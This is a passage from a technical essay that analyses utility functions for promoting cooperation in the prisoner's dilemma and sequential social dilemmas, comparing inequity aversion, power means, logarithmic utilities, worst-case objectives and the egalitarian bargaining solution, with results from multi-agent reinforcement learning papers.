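where an amount counts as zero if it doesn't apply. Later writers often call the two penalties envy and guilt. Collecting the terms gives ρ = β and σ = −α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and less than 1, and that α is at least as large as β because people mind being behind more than being ahead.

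An inequity-averse agent therefore never cooperates with a known defector, since σ is zero or less and the limit is above zero. It will cooperate with a known cooperator if β is at least 1/4. Envy leaves mutual cooperation an equilibrium but makes it riskier to attempt. With β = 1/2 and no envy, the agent should cooperate if its partner is more than 50% likely to cooperate, though Fehr and Schmidt's assumption rules out this combination. With the same β and α = 1, the threshold rises to 83%, because being exploited is now worth 1 − 4 = −3.

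| Utility | ρ | σ | Exploiting a cooperator | Being exploited | Cooperates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1 | never |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 | always |
| Weights fitted to people | 0.42 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 1.1 | p is above 0.57 |
| Inequity aversion (β = 0.5, α = 1) | 0.5 | −1 | 3 | −3 | p is above 0.83 |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | p is above 0.25 |

The minimum corresponds to β = 1 and α = 0, which breaks both of Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions. They exclude β = 1 because a person with that value would be willing to throw away a dollar to reduce a lead, which they find "very implausible". Their objection is about people, but a designer can give an agent any β. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, β = 1 does no harm, because no action destroys the agent's own payoff without affecting its partner.

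Envy becomes useful when agents can punish. An agent that is behind will give up 1 unit of payoff if this lowers the other player's payoff by at least (1 + α)/α, which is 1.25 when α = 4. A selfish agent would give up payoff to punish only if it gained from this later.

### Guilt and envy in learning agents

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gave this utility to groups of five learning agents. They played versions of Clean Up and Commons Harvest in which an agent could also fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and its target's by 50. Agents in these games receive rewards at different times, so comparing their rewards at a single step would mean little. Each agent instead compared running totals of everyone's rewards, in which older rewards gradually counted for less.

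In Clean Up, agents with guilt alone reached a high total reward, with two of the five doing most of the cleaning. Envy didn't help. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped slightly and envy helped much more, even when only one of the five agents had it. That agent fined the ones that picked too many apples, and the others learned to pick fewer.

Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what each game requires. In Clean Up, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this makes apples grow for the others. In Commons Harvest, agents have to refrain from overharvesting, and guilt is a noisy signal because it depends on a constantly changing arrangement of apples. A fine, by contrast, arrives just when an agent overharvests. Delaying the guilt or envy signal removed its benefit, which suggests that the penalties worked largely by giving immediate feedback about harm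 that would otherwise show up much later.

The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. In the running example, an agent with that little guilt would still exploit a cooperator, because doing so gives it a utility of 4.8, against 4 for cooperating. The running totals may explain why so little guilt was enough in the grid worlds, because an agent incurs the penalty again at every step until its lead fades. If the total kept 95% of its value from one step to the next, an apple that put an agent ahead would lead to penalties adding up to 0.05 × 20 = 1, as much as the reward for the apple. A weight that works in one kind of game therefore won't necessarily work in the other.

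Both methods had drawbacks. Fines used up a large part of the rewards in Commons Harvest. In Clean Up, cooperation lasted only if most of the group had guilt, and Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". The matrix game suggests another reason why so many guilty agents are needed. An agent with guilt but no envy has σ = 0, so it has a reason to cooperate only if enough of the others do.

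### Power means

Another way to get from the average to the minimum is to change the kind of mean. The *power mean* of two positive payoffs x and y with exponent q is

((x^q + y^q)/2)^(1/q).

When the exponent q is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As q approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, the square root of x times y. At −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as q falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Lower exponents put more weight on the worse-off player. With payoffs of 5 and 1, a small gain to the worse-off player raises the average as much as the same gain to the better-off player would, the geometric mean 5 times as much, and the harmonic mean 25 times as much.

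When both players get the same payoff, every power mean equals that payoff, so only the value of an outcome with one defector changes. In the running example, that value falls from 3 for the average to 2.24 for the geometric mean, 1.67 for the harmonic mean and 1 for the minimum. All of these are below R = 4, so cooperation is always the best reply to cooperation. Cooperation is also the best reply to defection as long as the value is above P = 2. The value is below 2 when the exponent q is less than about −0.35, which lies between the geometric and harmonic means, and mutual defection becomes a second equilibrium.

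The table gives the condition for cooperating under each mean, for the same four sets of payoffs as before.

| T, R, P, S | Average | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 2, 1 | always | always | p above 0.13 | p above 0.25 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | always | p above 0.25 | p above 0.25 | p above 0.25 |
| 8, 4, 2, 1 | p below 0.83 | always | p above 0.09 | p above 0.25 |
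| 5, 4, 3.5, 1 | p above 0.33 | p above 0.42 | p above 0.44 | p above 0.45 |

With T = 8, the geometric mean makes cooperation dominant, but the average and the minimum do not. The geometric mean of 8 and 1 is 2.83, which lies between P and R, while their average is above R. Any exponent between about −0.69 and 0.69 has the same effect. When both agents cooperate, their total payoff is lower than if one of them defected, but they no longer have to settle which of them should defect.

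The row with S = 0 shows a weakness of the geometric and harmonic means. Both means of 5 and 0 are 0 (the harmonic mean as a limit), so they behave exactly like the minimum. Adding 1 to every payoff would make them differ from the minimum again. Multiplying both players' payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change the choices that power means lead to, but adding a constant can.

In any one game, a power mean is equivalent to some pair of weights ρ and σ that add up to 1. With the payoffs in the running example, the geometric mean corresponds to ρ = 0.69 and σ = 0.31, and the harmonic mean to ρ = 0.83 and σ = 0.17. When the weights add up to 1, exploiting and being exploited have the same utility, so two agents with the same weights rank every outcome alike. Other pairs of weights let a designer make being exploited worse than exploiting, but then the agents can disagree about which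 of them should defect.

### Logarithms of payoffs

The geometric mean weighs both players equally. Xu and colleagues, whose logarithmic utility came up earlier as a remedy for payoffs in different units, let the agent favour itself:

utility = log(own payoff) + w × log(other player's payoff).

The agent is selfish when w = 0. With w = 1, its utility is the logarithm of the product of the payoffs, so it ranks outcomes in the same order as the geometric mean. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the players' payoffs is known as *proportional fairness*, a rule that engineers first used for sharing capacity in telecommunications networks. If a proportionally fair division is changed, the percentage gains of the players who benefit add up to no more than the percentage losses of the others.

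Mutual cooperation is worth (1 + w) log R, and exploiting a cooperator is worth log T + w log S. Comparing the two gives the threshold mentioned earlier, (log T − log R)/(log R − log S), or about 0.16 in the running example, above which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Xu and colleagues call it the game's altruism level. They don't ask when cooperation is also the best reply to defection, but the same steps give

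w ≥ (log P − log S)/(log T − log P),

which is log 2/log 2.5, or about 0.76.

If the utility added the payoffs instead of their logarithms, both thresholds would be 1/3. The thresholds differ with logarithms because logarithms measure proportional changes. Exploiting a cooperator raises the agent's payoff by 25%, from 4 to 5, and cuts the partner's by 75%, from 4 to 1, so a little concern for the partner is enough to prevent it. Cooperating with a defector halves the agent's payoff, from 2 to 1, and multiplies the partner's by 2.5, from 2 to 5, so the agent needs nearly as much concern for the partner as for itself.

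When the weight w is between 0.16 and 0.76, the agents are in a coordination game. A weight just above 0.16 supports cooperation only weakly. At w = 0.2, an agent should cooperate only if it thinks its partner is more than 90% likely to cooperate. At w = 0.5, that probability only has to exceed 33%.

The paper's general definition first subtracts the lowest payoff any player can get, but its analysis of the prisoner's dilemma omits this step and assumes that all payoffs are positive. In the running example, subtracting 1 from every payoff would leave an exploited player with 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Any positive w would then rule out exploiting a cooperator, and no w could make an agent cooperate with a defector.

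Xu and colleagues trained agents by applying the logarithm to each agent's expected discounted return over the whole game, so a cleaner's steps without reward caused no problem as long as it could expect some apples later. The logarithm makes an agent's influence on training inversely proportional to its expected return, as in the α-fair objective described earlier with α = 1.

Seven agents, each with its own network, trained in the SocialJax version of Clean Up. With w = 1, the group ate about 120 apples an episode by the end of training, while agents that maximised the plain sum levelled off near 40. Only two of the sum-maximising agents learned to harvest, and the rest cleaned or did nothing. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone eats the same amount and approaches 1 when one agent eats everything, was close to 0.8 for the sum-maximising group. The agents that maximised the sum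 of logarithms all ate similar amounts.

In this experiment, agents that maximised the sum of the returns, which ranks outcomes the same way as the average, collected only a third as many apples as agents with a fairer objective. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the credit-assignment problem that comes with a shared reward, and they think the logarithm reduces that problem. Training lasted only 300,000 steps, compared with 18 million at each retained share in the Melting Pot experiments by Willis and colleagues, so the sum-maximising agents might have caught up given longer.

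Xu and colleagues varied w and got the best results with less than full concern for the others. With an adapted version of proximal policy optimisation, the harvest was largest at w = 0.7, and harvest and equality were both lowest at w = 1. At w = 0.2, the agents coordinated less on cleaning and the harvest fell. A second algorithm did best at w = 0.5, but its training was so unstable that they found the results hard to interpret. They have no proof that either algorithm converges, and they note that apples grew back too quickly in their setting for seven agents to run short.

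### Combining a retained share with a power mean

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used a utility with one setting for altruism and another for fairness. It is a power mean in which the agent's own return has a weight of s and the other's 1 − s:

(s × own^q + (1 − s) × other^q)^(1/q).

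Lowering s makes the agent more altruistic, and lowering q makes it care more about equality. At q = 1 the utility is a plain weighted average, so it ignores inequality. The paper says this happens at q = 0, which contradicts its own formula.

Wei and colleagues searched over settings and chose s = 0.3 and q = 0.2 for Clean Up, so each agent cared more about its partner's return than its own. In the running example, such an agent would prefer being exploited (utility 3.2) to exploiting a cooperator (utility 1.7), and cooperation would be dominant.

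They trained pairs of agents in a hard version of Clean Up in which the cleaning beam failed half the time, and ran each design ten times. The utility used discounted future returns instead of the reward at each step. The table compares the pairs with selfish agents, averaging agents and agents whose utility includes the guilt and envy terms from Hughes and colleagues.

| Utility | Total reward per step | Equality | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
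|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted power mean | 0.31 | 0.77 | 9 of 10 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 of 10 |
| Own reward | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.14 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |

The averaging pairs cleaned almost as often as the pairs with the weighted power mean (0.28 times per step against 0.30) but collected little more than half as many apples. One agent did all the cleaning and the other did nearly all the picking. Averaging doesn't penalize that division of labour in itself, but here it was inefficient, perhaps because a single picker couldn't keep up. With the ordinary cleaning beam, the weighted power mean had a smaller advantage, and both of its agents cleaned in six of ten runs. It also had two parameters, tuned in the search over settings, that the selfish and averaging agents didn't have.

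Wei and colleagues then varied s and q separately. Lowering s from 0.9 to 0.1 made the pair clean more, though at the lowest values they shared both the rewards and the cleaning much less equally. Lowering q from 1 to −0.2 hardly changed how much the pair cleaned, but they shared both the cleaning and the apples more evenly.

In Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest, all four designs produced fairly equal rewards, with equality scores from 0.88 to 0.99, so there was little inequality to reduce. Agents using the weighted power mean still earned the most, 0.72 per step compared with 0.58 for averaging agents, but this comparison used a single random seed. With five agents and s = 0.3, changing q from 1 to −1 made no clear difference. The harvest improved only at q = −10, where the utility is close to the minimum, and the agents still overharvested somewhat.

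## Averages and minima taken over many rounds

An agent that plays many rounds needs a rule for combining payoffs across rounds as well as a rule for combining the two players' payoffs. Q-learners usually add up discounted payoffs, but a designer could use the average over all rounds or the payoff from the worst round instead. The order of the two steps also matters, because taking the smaller payoff in each round and then averaging can rank outcomes differently from averaging each player's payoffs and then taking the smaller average.

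### The long-run average and the worst round

The *long-run average* is the number that an agent's mean payoff per round approaches as the game goes on. An agent that earns 1 in each of its first 1,000 rounds and 4 in every later round has a mean of 3.7 after 10,000 rounds and 3.997 after a million. Its long-run average is 4, because the effect of any finite stretch of rounds on the mean shrinks toward zero.

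A finite period of exploration therefore does not lower the long-run average, as long as it does no lasting harm. Against win-stay, lose-shift, an exploratory defection leads to only one round of mutual defection. Against grim trigger, the same defection lowers the average from 4 to 2, because the partner never cooperates again. An agent that maximizes the long-run average also has no reason to learn quickly, since ten million rounds of exploration affect the average no more than ten do.

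*Worst-round utility* is the lowest payoff the agent gets in any round. An agent that always cooperates with a grim-trigger opponent scores 4. An agent that defects gets 5 once and at most 2 in each later round, so it scores at most 2. Since R > P in every prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is always better against this opponent, whatever the discount factor.

A single round of punishment lowers the score to 2, so the partner doesn't have to retaliate forever. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore an equilibrium under this utility in every prisoner's dilemma. That includes the game with R = 32 studied by Kasberger and colleagues, where no discount factor makes the strategy an equilibrium for agents that add up their payoffs.

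This works however little weight an agent gives to later rounds. It can fail if δ is the chance that another round follows, because the game may end before the partner retaliates. An agent that defects in round 1 scores 5 with probability 1 − δ and 2 with probability δ, so its expected score is 5 − 3δ. This is above 4 if δ is below 1/3, the same threshold as for an ordinary selfish agent facing grim trigger. Once the agent has earned 4 in a round, its score can't rise above 4, so it gains nothing by exploiting its partner after the first round, even if both players know which round is the last.

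Under worst-round utility, an agent has no temptation to exploit its partner but still has reason to fear being exploited. In a known last round after steady cooperation, both actions score 4 if the partner cooperates. If the partner defects, cooperating scores 1 and defecting scores 2, so any doubt that the partner will cooperate makes defection the better choice.

Doubt about the partner also matters in the first round. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability p and otherwise always defects. Opening with cooperation gives an expected minimum of 1 + 3p, while opening with defection gives 2 against either partner, so cooperation is worthwhile only if p is above 1/3. A selfish agent with δ = 0.9 needed p to be above only 1/18. For an agent that maximises its long-run average, any p above zero is enough, because cooperating once reveals the partner's strategy without lowering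 that average.

### When one bad round fixes the score

A worst-round score can never rise, so once an agent has earned S, its score stays at 1. Suppose two agents intend to cooperate but each picks its move at random in one round in twenty. Each earns S about once every 41 rounds and has an 8% chance of avoiding it for 100 rounds.

A round of mutual defection also caps the score at 2, which the agent can secure by defecting from then on. Trying to restore cooperation risks lowering the score to 1 and can't raise it above 2, so the agent should keep defecting even if the partner is probably willing to cooperate again.

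An agent with a perfect record has a similar problem in a long game. If the partner defects by mistake in 1% of rounds, steady cooperation scores 4 when there are no mistakes and 1 otherwise, so its expected score over n rounds is 1 + 3 × 0.99^n. Permanent defection scores 2, which is higher in any game of 110 rounds or more. A utility that made cooperation attractive to the most impatient agent therefore makes defection the better choice when the game is long and the partner sometimes defects by mistake.

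*Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) shows how to train an agent with standard algorithms to maximize its lowest payoff over many rounds. The agent keeps track of its lowest payoff so far, h. Its reward in the first round is its payoff, and its reward in each later round is min(0, r − h), where r is the new payoff. For payoffs of 4, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the rewards are 4, 0, −3, 0 and 0, which add up to the lowest payoff, 1.

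The agent needs this memory because its best action can depend on what has already happened, as it does after a mutual defection. But after an S, every later reward is zero, so the agent learns nothing more until a new game begins. The simplest fix is to split training into many separate games.

Another repair is to count only future rounds. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* that an algorithm can compute many summaries of a reward sequence one step at a time, as it does a sum. In Q-learning without random events, the target for the minimum is the smaller of the current reward and the highest Q-value in the next state, instead of the reward plus the discounted Q-value. If exploiting a cooperator gives a reward of 5 but the highest Q-value in the next state is 2, the target for exploiting is 2. An S from an earlier round does not affect these values,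 so an agent can still prefer cooperation after receiving one.

Tang and colleagues tested this on several control tasks. In a simulated moon landing, an agent trained on the minimum came down cautiously and avoided sudden changes of thrust, whereas one trained on the maximum often flew erratically. They didn't discount the minimum in that task, although their method allows it. With positive payoffs, discounting would push the minimum towards zero however well the agent played. At δ = 0.5, for example, steady cooperation would count as 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and so on.

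Looking only ahead can give the wrong value when the partner is unpredictable. Suppose the agent has just received 2 from mutual defection, one round remains, and it plans to cooperate with a partner that will cooperate with probability 0.9. The lower payoff of the two rounds will be 2 with probability 0.9 and 1 otherwise, which averages 1.9. An algorithm that replaces the last round with its expected payoff of 3.7 takes the lower of 2 and 3.7, which is 2, so it misses the risk of receiving 1. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave most of it to future work. The method of Nägele and colleagues gets such cases right, but it also keeps the old score that makes later rounds irrelevant.

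A designer could also take the minimum over only the payoffs that keep recurring, however long the game goes on. An S from early exploration then no longer counts, but if the partner makes a mistake in 1% of rounds forever, the score is still 1.

### Heger's worst case and milder versions

*Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) uses the minimum differently. The agent adds up its discounted payoffs over all rounds as usual, but it picks the policy whose worst possible total is highest, instead of the one with the highest expected total. Later payoffs can therefore make up for a single low one.

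Heger's learning rule, Q̂-learning, does have a one-way memory, though. Tosatto (2018), in *Risk Aware RL*, writes it in terms of rewards as

new Q(s, a) = the smaller of old Q(s, a) and r + δ × the highest Q in the next state.

The estimates start high and can only fall. A memoryless agent with δ = 0 lowers its estimate for cooperating to 1 the first time it cooperates and its partner defects, and its estimate for defecting to 2 after one mutual defection. Once both have happened, it prefers to defect, even if the partner cooperates in every later round.

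The later paper *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* describes the worst-case criterion as typically too restrictive, and *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) says it can produce overly pessimistic policies. Heger himself proposed a milder version in which, according to *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), extremely rare outcomes do not affect the policy.

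The same idea could fix worst-round utility. If a partner makes mistakes in 1% of rounds, an agent that ignores its worst 5% of rounds scores 4 for steady cooperation. But it also scores 4 if the partner deliberately exploits it in 4% of rounds, so it has no reason to object. Using the average of the worst 5% of rounds avoids this, because each additional S lowers the score. The average is 3.4 with mistakes in 1% of rounds and 1.6 with exploitation in 4%. People in finance and engineering call this measure *conditional value at risk* and usually apply it to possible outcomes instead of rounds.

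### Taking turns

With two players and many rounds, the result can depend on whether we take the minimum over the players before or after averaging over the rounds. If two agents take turns exploiting each other, the payoffs alternate between (5, 1) and (1, 5). The smaller payoff is 1 in every round, so the average of the minima is 1. But each agent averages 3, so the minimum of the averages is 3.

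| Pattern of play | Average of the per-round minima | Minimum of the long-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| The agents take turns exploiting each other | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 |
| One agent always exploits the other | 1 | 1 |
| The agents take turns, with T = 8 | 1 | 4.5 |

Turn-taking is worse than mutual defection when measured by the smaller payoff in each round, but better when measured by the smaller long-run average. With T = 8, it also beats mutual cooperation on the long-run measure. An agent that maximises the smaller payoff in each round can ignore the condition 2R > T + S. For an agent that maximises the smaller long-run average, mutual cooperation is the best pattern only when that condition holds.

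The average of the minima never exceeds the minimum of the averages, and the two are equal only if the same player is worse off, or tied, in every round. Mandal and Gan use the same fact about training episodes, where the sum of the episode minima is at most the minimum of the total returns. Their algorithm for the minimum of the total returns uses two learners. One chooses the policy, and the other chooses how much weight each agent's reward gets. The second learner tries to minimize the weighted reward, so it moves weight towards agents that are doing badly, which rewards the first learner for helping them.

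Agents that want to maximise the smaller total will also compensate each other. Suppose one has earned 10 so far and the other 16. If both cooperate in the next round, the totals are 14 and 20. If the poorer agent exploits the richer one, the totals are 15 and 17, so both agents prefer this. After that round they should cooperate again, since a second exploitation would make the smaller total 18 instead of 19. An agent that considers only the smaller payoff in each round never prefers such compensation.

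The order of combining players and rounds matters only when the agent averages over one and takes the minimum over the other. Averaging over both gives 3 for turn-taking in either order, and taking the minimum over both always gives the lowest payoff in the whole record.

### Random play

The same issue arises when agents choose at random. If a fair coin decides which agent exploits the other, the smaller payoff is always 1, so the expected minimum is 1. But each agent's expected payoff is 3, so the minimum of the expected payoffs is 3.

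Researchers who study agents with several objectives use the term *expected scalarised returns* for applying the utility function to each outcome and then taking the expected value. They use *scalarised expected returns* for taking the expected payoffs first and then applying the utility function. *A utility-based analysis of equilibria in multi-objective normal form games* (Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues, 2020) proves that the two give the same result when the utility is a weighted sum, which covers the average and every retained share. With other utilities they can lead to different equilibria. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) shows that a game can have equilibria under each criterion but none in common.

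In research on multi-objective decision making, the utility usually combines different things that one agent cares about. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, use the example of commuters who choose between a cheap, slow train and an expensive, fast taxi. A commuter with a monthly budget who must be on time at least 75% of the time cares about averages over the month, while one who can't be late on any day cares about each trip. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs take the place of cost and time, and the designer has to decide whether unfairness in one round can make up for unfairness in another.

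*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues for judging each outcome separately. In its two-user example, one policy has a fairness score of 0 in every episode but 0.5 when the score is computed from expected payoffs. Another policy scores just under 0.5 in every episode, yet ranks lower when expected payoffs are used. This argument is good when each episode affects different people, but weaker when the same two players meet repeatedly, because the player who loses one round can win the next.

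The choice also changes how an agent should respond to an unreliable partner. Suppose the partner cooperates at random 60% of the time. If the agent always cooperates, it averages 2.8 and the partner averages 4.4. If it always defects, it averages 3.8 and the partner averages 1.4. An agent that maximises the expected value of the smaller payoff should always cooperate, because 60% is above its threshold of 25%. An agent that maximises the smaller expected payoff does better by also cooperating 60% of the time, which gives each player an average of 3.2.

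An agent that maximises the smaller of the two average payoffs should match its partner's rate of cooperation in every prisoner's dilemma. If it cooperates more often than its partner, it is behind and can raise its own average by cooperating less. If it cooperates less often, it is ahead and can raise its partner's average by cooperating more. Such an agent never ends up worse off than its partner on average, but any shared rate of cooperation is an equilibrium, including zero. Two of these agents that both cooperate 60% of the time have no reason to move towards full cooperation. Two agents that maximise the expected value of each round's smaller payoff would have a reason to, because each expects the other to cooperate more than a quarter of the time.

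An ordinary Q-learner that receives the smaller payoff as its reward maximises the expected value of that smaller payoff. To maximise the smaller of the two players' expected payoffs, the learner must estimate each player's payoff separately for each action and combine the estimates only when it chooses. Rădulescu and colleagues trained agents this way, with an estimate for each objective, and let them choose the best mixture of actions.

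They also prove that a game may have no equilibrium when the utility function is applied after averaging. In their example, both agents receive the same pair of numbers, which always add up to 4. One agent's utility is the sum of the numbers' squares, which grows as they move further apart, while the other's is their product, which is highest when they are equal. Whatever the agents do, at least one of them can raise its utility by changing its strategy. The minimum doesn't cause this problem, because a mixture of two actions never has a lower utility than the weighted average of their separate utilities, and a standard theorem guarantees an equilibrium in that case.

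### The egalitarian bargaining solution

The *egalitarian bargaining solution* averages first and takes the minimum second, but it measures each player's gain as the average payoff above that player's security level. It selects the pattern of play that makes the smaller gain as large as possible. If several patterns tie, it selects the one that gives the most to the player with the larger gain.

In the running example, both players have a security level of 2. Mutual cooperation gives each a gain of 2, while taking turns gives each a gain of 1, so the solution is mutual cooperation. With T = 8, taking turns gives each a gain of 2.5 and becomes the solution. Both arrangements give each player more than its security level, so the folk theorem implies that sufficiently patient selfish players could also sustain either one in equilibrium.

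*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) compares the egalitarian solution with others in a slightly lopsided prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation pays each player 0.8 and mutual defection 0.3. A lone defector gets 1.8, while the exploited player gets 0.1 if it is the first player and 0 if it is the second. The combined payoff is highest when the second player always exploits the first, but the first player then gets 0.1, less than the 0.3 it could guarantee itself by defecting. Under the egalitarian solution, the players take turns exploiting each other, the second slightly more often, and each averages just over 0.92.

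Measuring gains from the security level removes the effect of a fixed fee paid to one player, but not the effect of different units. In the earlier example where player 1's payoffs are in dollars and player 2's in dimes, mutual cooperation brings gains of 2 and 20. If player 1 exploits player 2, the gains are 3 and −10. If a designer treats these numbers as comparable, the smaller average gain is highest when player 1 exploits player 2 in about 58% of rounds and both cooperate in the rest, which makes both average gains about 2.58. Mutual cooperation was still the best outcome when the designer took the smaller gain in each round, but averaging first lets player 2's gains from cooperation offset its losses from being exploited.

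### Learning the solution

Tossou and colleagues designed an algorithm that two players can both use when they don't know the payoffs at first. The payoffs vary at random around fixed averages, and both players see both payoffs after every round.

1. For each of the four pairs of actions, it records both players' average payoffs and a margin of error. The margin shrinks roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of tries, so four times as many tries halve it.
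2. It assumes that every payoff is at the top of its margin. This optimism leads the players to try actions they know little about.
3. It estimates each player's security level and subtracts it from that player's payoffs.
4. It goes through all combinations of two pairs of actions and calculates how often to play each. If one player gains more from the first pair and the other gains more from the second, it chooses frequencies that make their average gains equal. It then picks the combination with the highest smaller gain. Tossou and colleagues prove that no solution needs more than two pairs of actions.
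5. The players follow this plan, choosing in each round the pair that is furthest behind its planned frequency. When the number of tries for any pair has doubled, they calculate a new plan.

When an estimate is still too uncertain, the algorithm departs from the plan and plays the pair of actions responsible for the uncertainty. It does the same when a small error might be causing it to miss a much better result for one player.

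Both players see the same record and do the same calculation, so they can take turns without sending messages. They only need to agree beforehand on an order for the actions and on who is player 1. This solves the problem two identical averaging agents had with T = 8, where neither could tell which of them should defect.

A fast learner and a slow one can have the same long-run average, so Tossou and colleagues measure *regret*, the difference between what a player would have earned under the egalitarian solution from the start and what it actually earned, for whichever player lost more. They prove that, with high probability, regret after n rounds grows no faster than n^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. The bound on average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

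A single agent learning alone can usually achieve regret of order √n, so halving its average regret takes only four times as many rounds. Learning the egalitarian solution is harder because a tiny change in one player's payoffs can cause a large change in what the other receives. Suppose player 1 gets 0.5 whatever happens, while player 2 gets 1 from one pair of actions and 0.5 from the rest. The egalitarian solution is the pair that gives player 2 a payoff of 1. If another pair instead gave both players 0.5 + ε, where ε is very small, the solution would switch to that pair, and player 2 would lose almost half its payoff.

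The players need about 1/ε² tries to detect such a difference. If ε is 1/n^(1/3), that takes n^(2/3) tries, and player 2 loses half a point on each if the difference doesn't exist. If they skip the tries and the difference does exist, player 1 loses ε in each of n rounds, which again adds up to n^(2/3). Tossou and colleagues use this example to prove that no algorithm can do much better in every game. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this feature, so learning may be faster there, though their general bound doesn't show how much faster.

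The guarantee also takes many rounds to become useful. For a game with four pairs of actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, the main term of the bound is larger than the greatest possible loss for about the first 78,000 rounds. It takes about 130 million rounds to fall to 0.1 per round. Actual losses could be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for the hardest games.

Against an arbitrary opponent, the agent instead plays for its security level. With high probability, its total payoff after n rounds falls short of n times that level by at most order √n. This holds whatever the opponent does, provided the opponent can't see the agent's random choices. In the running example, the guarantee is close to 2 a round, even against a different program that would have been willing to cooperate for 4.

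The agent has to know in advance which kind of opponent it faces, because the algorithm doesn't infer this from the opponent's behaviour. If the agent wrongly assumes that a permanent defector is running the same algorithm, the guarantee for that case doesn't apply, and the agent could keep cooperating and earn 1 a round.

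## Agents that plan for the worst opponent they consider possible

An agent can also take the minimum over what its opponent might do, instead of over players or rounds. Its utility is still its own payoff, but it chooses the plan with the best worst case. If it considers every opponent possible, it always defects, which guarantees its security level of 2 a round. Cooperating in a fraction f of rounds guarantees only 2 − f a round, or 1 if it always cooperates, because the opponent might always defect.

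This agent defects even against a partner that would have returned its cooperation. This is due more to the range of opponents it considers than to its planning for the worst. Suppose the agent considers only partners that cooperate in the round after it cooperates, and assumes nothing about what they do after it defects. Steady cooperation then guarantees 4 in each round from the second on, while steady defection still guarantees only 2. Planning for the worst now leads the agent to cooperate, so it needs a good way to decide which opponents to consider.

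### A partner as complex as the learner

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for each strategy its partner might use and updates these probabilities as it plays. It can learn to predict the partner if it gave the partner's actual strategy some positive probability at the start, a condition Kalai and Lehrer called a *grain of truth* in 1993. The condition is hard to meet when the partner is the same kind of learner, because each learner's strategy depends on its beliefs about the other. If each tried to predict the other by simulating it, neither simulation would end.

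Kalai and Lehrer gave a small example in which the condition holds. Each player believes that the other follows grim trigger up to some unknown round and defects from then on. A patient agent that is sure its partner will start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, and its partner considers this plan possible too. The players' beliefs are then consistent, but the players cooperate only as long as those beliefs make it worthwhile.

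*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a far larger class, which contains every computable strategy and the best plans for players who are uncertain which of these strategies they face. The players share a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program is likely to do, even if the program itself consults the oracle. If a program asks which of two moves it is more likely to make and then makes the other one, any fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction by giving each answer with equal probability.

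With this oracle, Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. That doesn't guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. All players must also use the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

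### Sets of possibilities instead of probabilities

*Infra-Bayesianism*, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel set out in 2020, drops the requirement that the learner can describe its environment exactly. A hypothesis can be a set of possible environments without probabilities, and the agent judges a plan by how it does in the worst one. Such a hypothesis can be true of a partner too complex for the agent to model. For example, "the partner cooperates after I cooperate" is true of any program that reciprocates cooperation, however large it is and whatever else it does.

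*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it describes as the first proof-of-concept learner of this kind. In one experiment, the learner chose repeatedly between two slot machines, one paying 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, without knowing at first which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better machine also occasionally cost the player 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse case instead of assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

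When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss compared with the best policy was 9.6. A Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds only a 1% chance lost about 610, though one with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent lost 39.6 and a Bayesian agent with the correct prior lost 0.4. Choosing the worse machine in a safe world loses 0.4 on average, so the infra-Bayesian agent typically chose it 99 times and the Bayesian agent once. The agent that defects to protect its security level similarly gives up reward when its partner is willing to cooperate.

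### How haggling works

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post that develops an idea of Kosoy's, proposes a learner for repeated games that avoids much of this drawback. The learner plans for the worst case within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is true. It knows its own payoffs but doesn't need to know its partner's.

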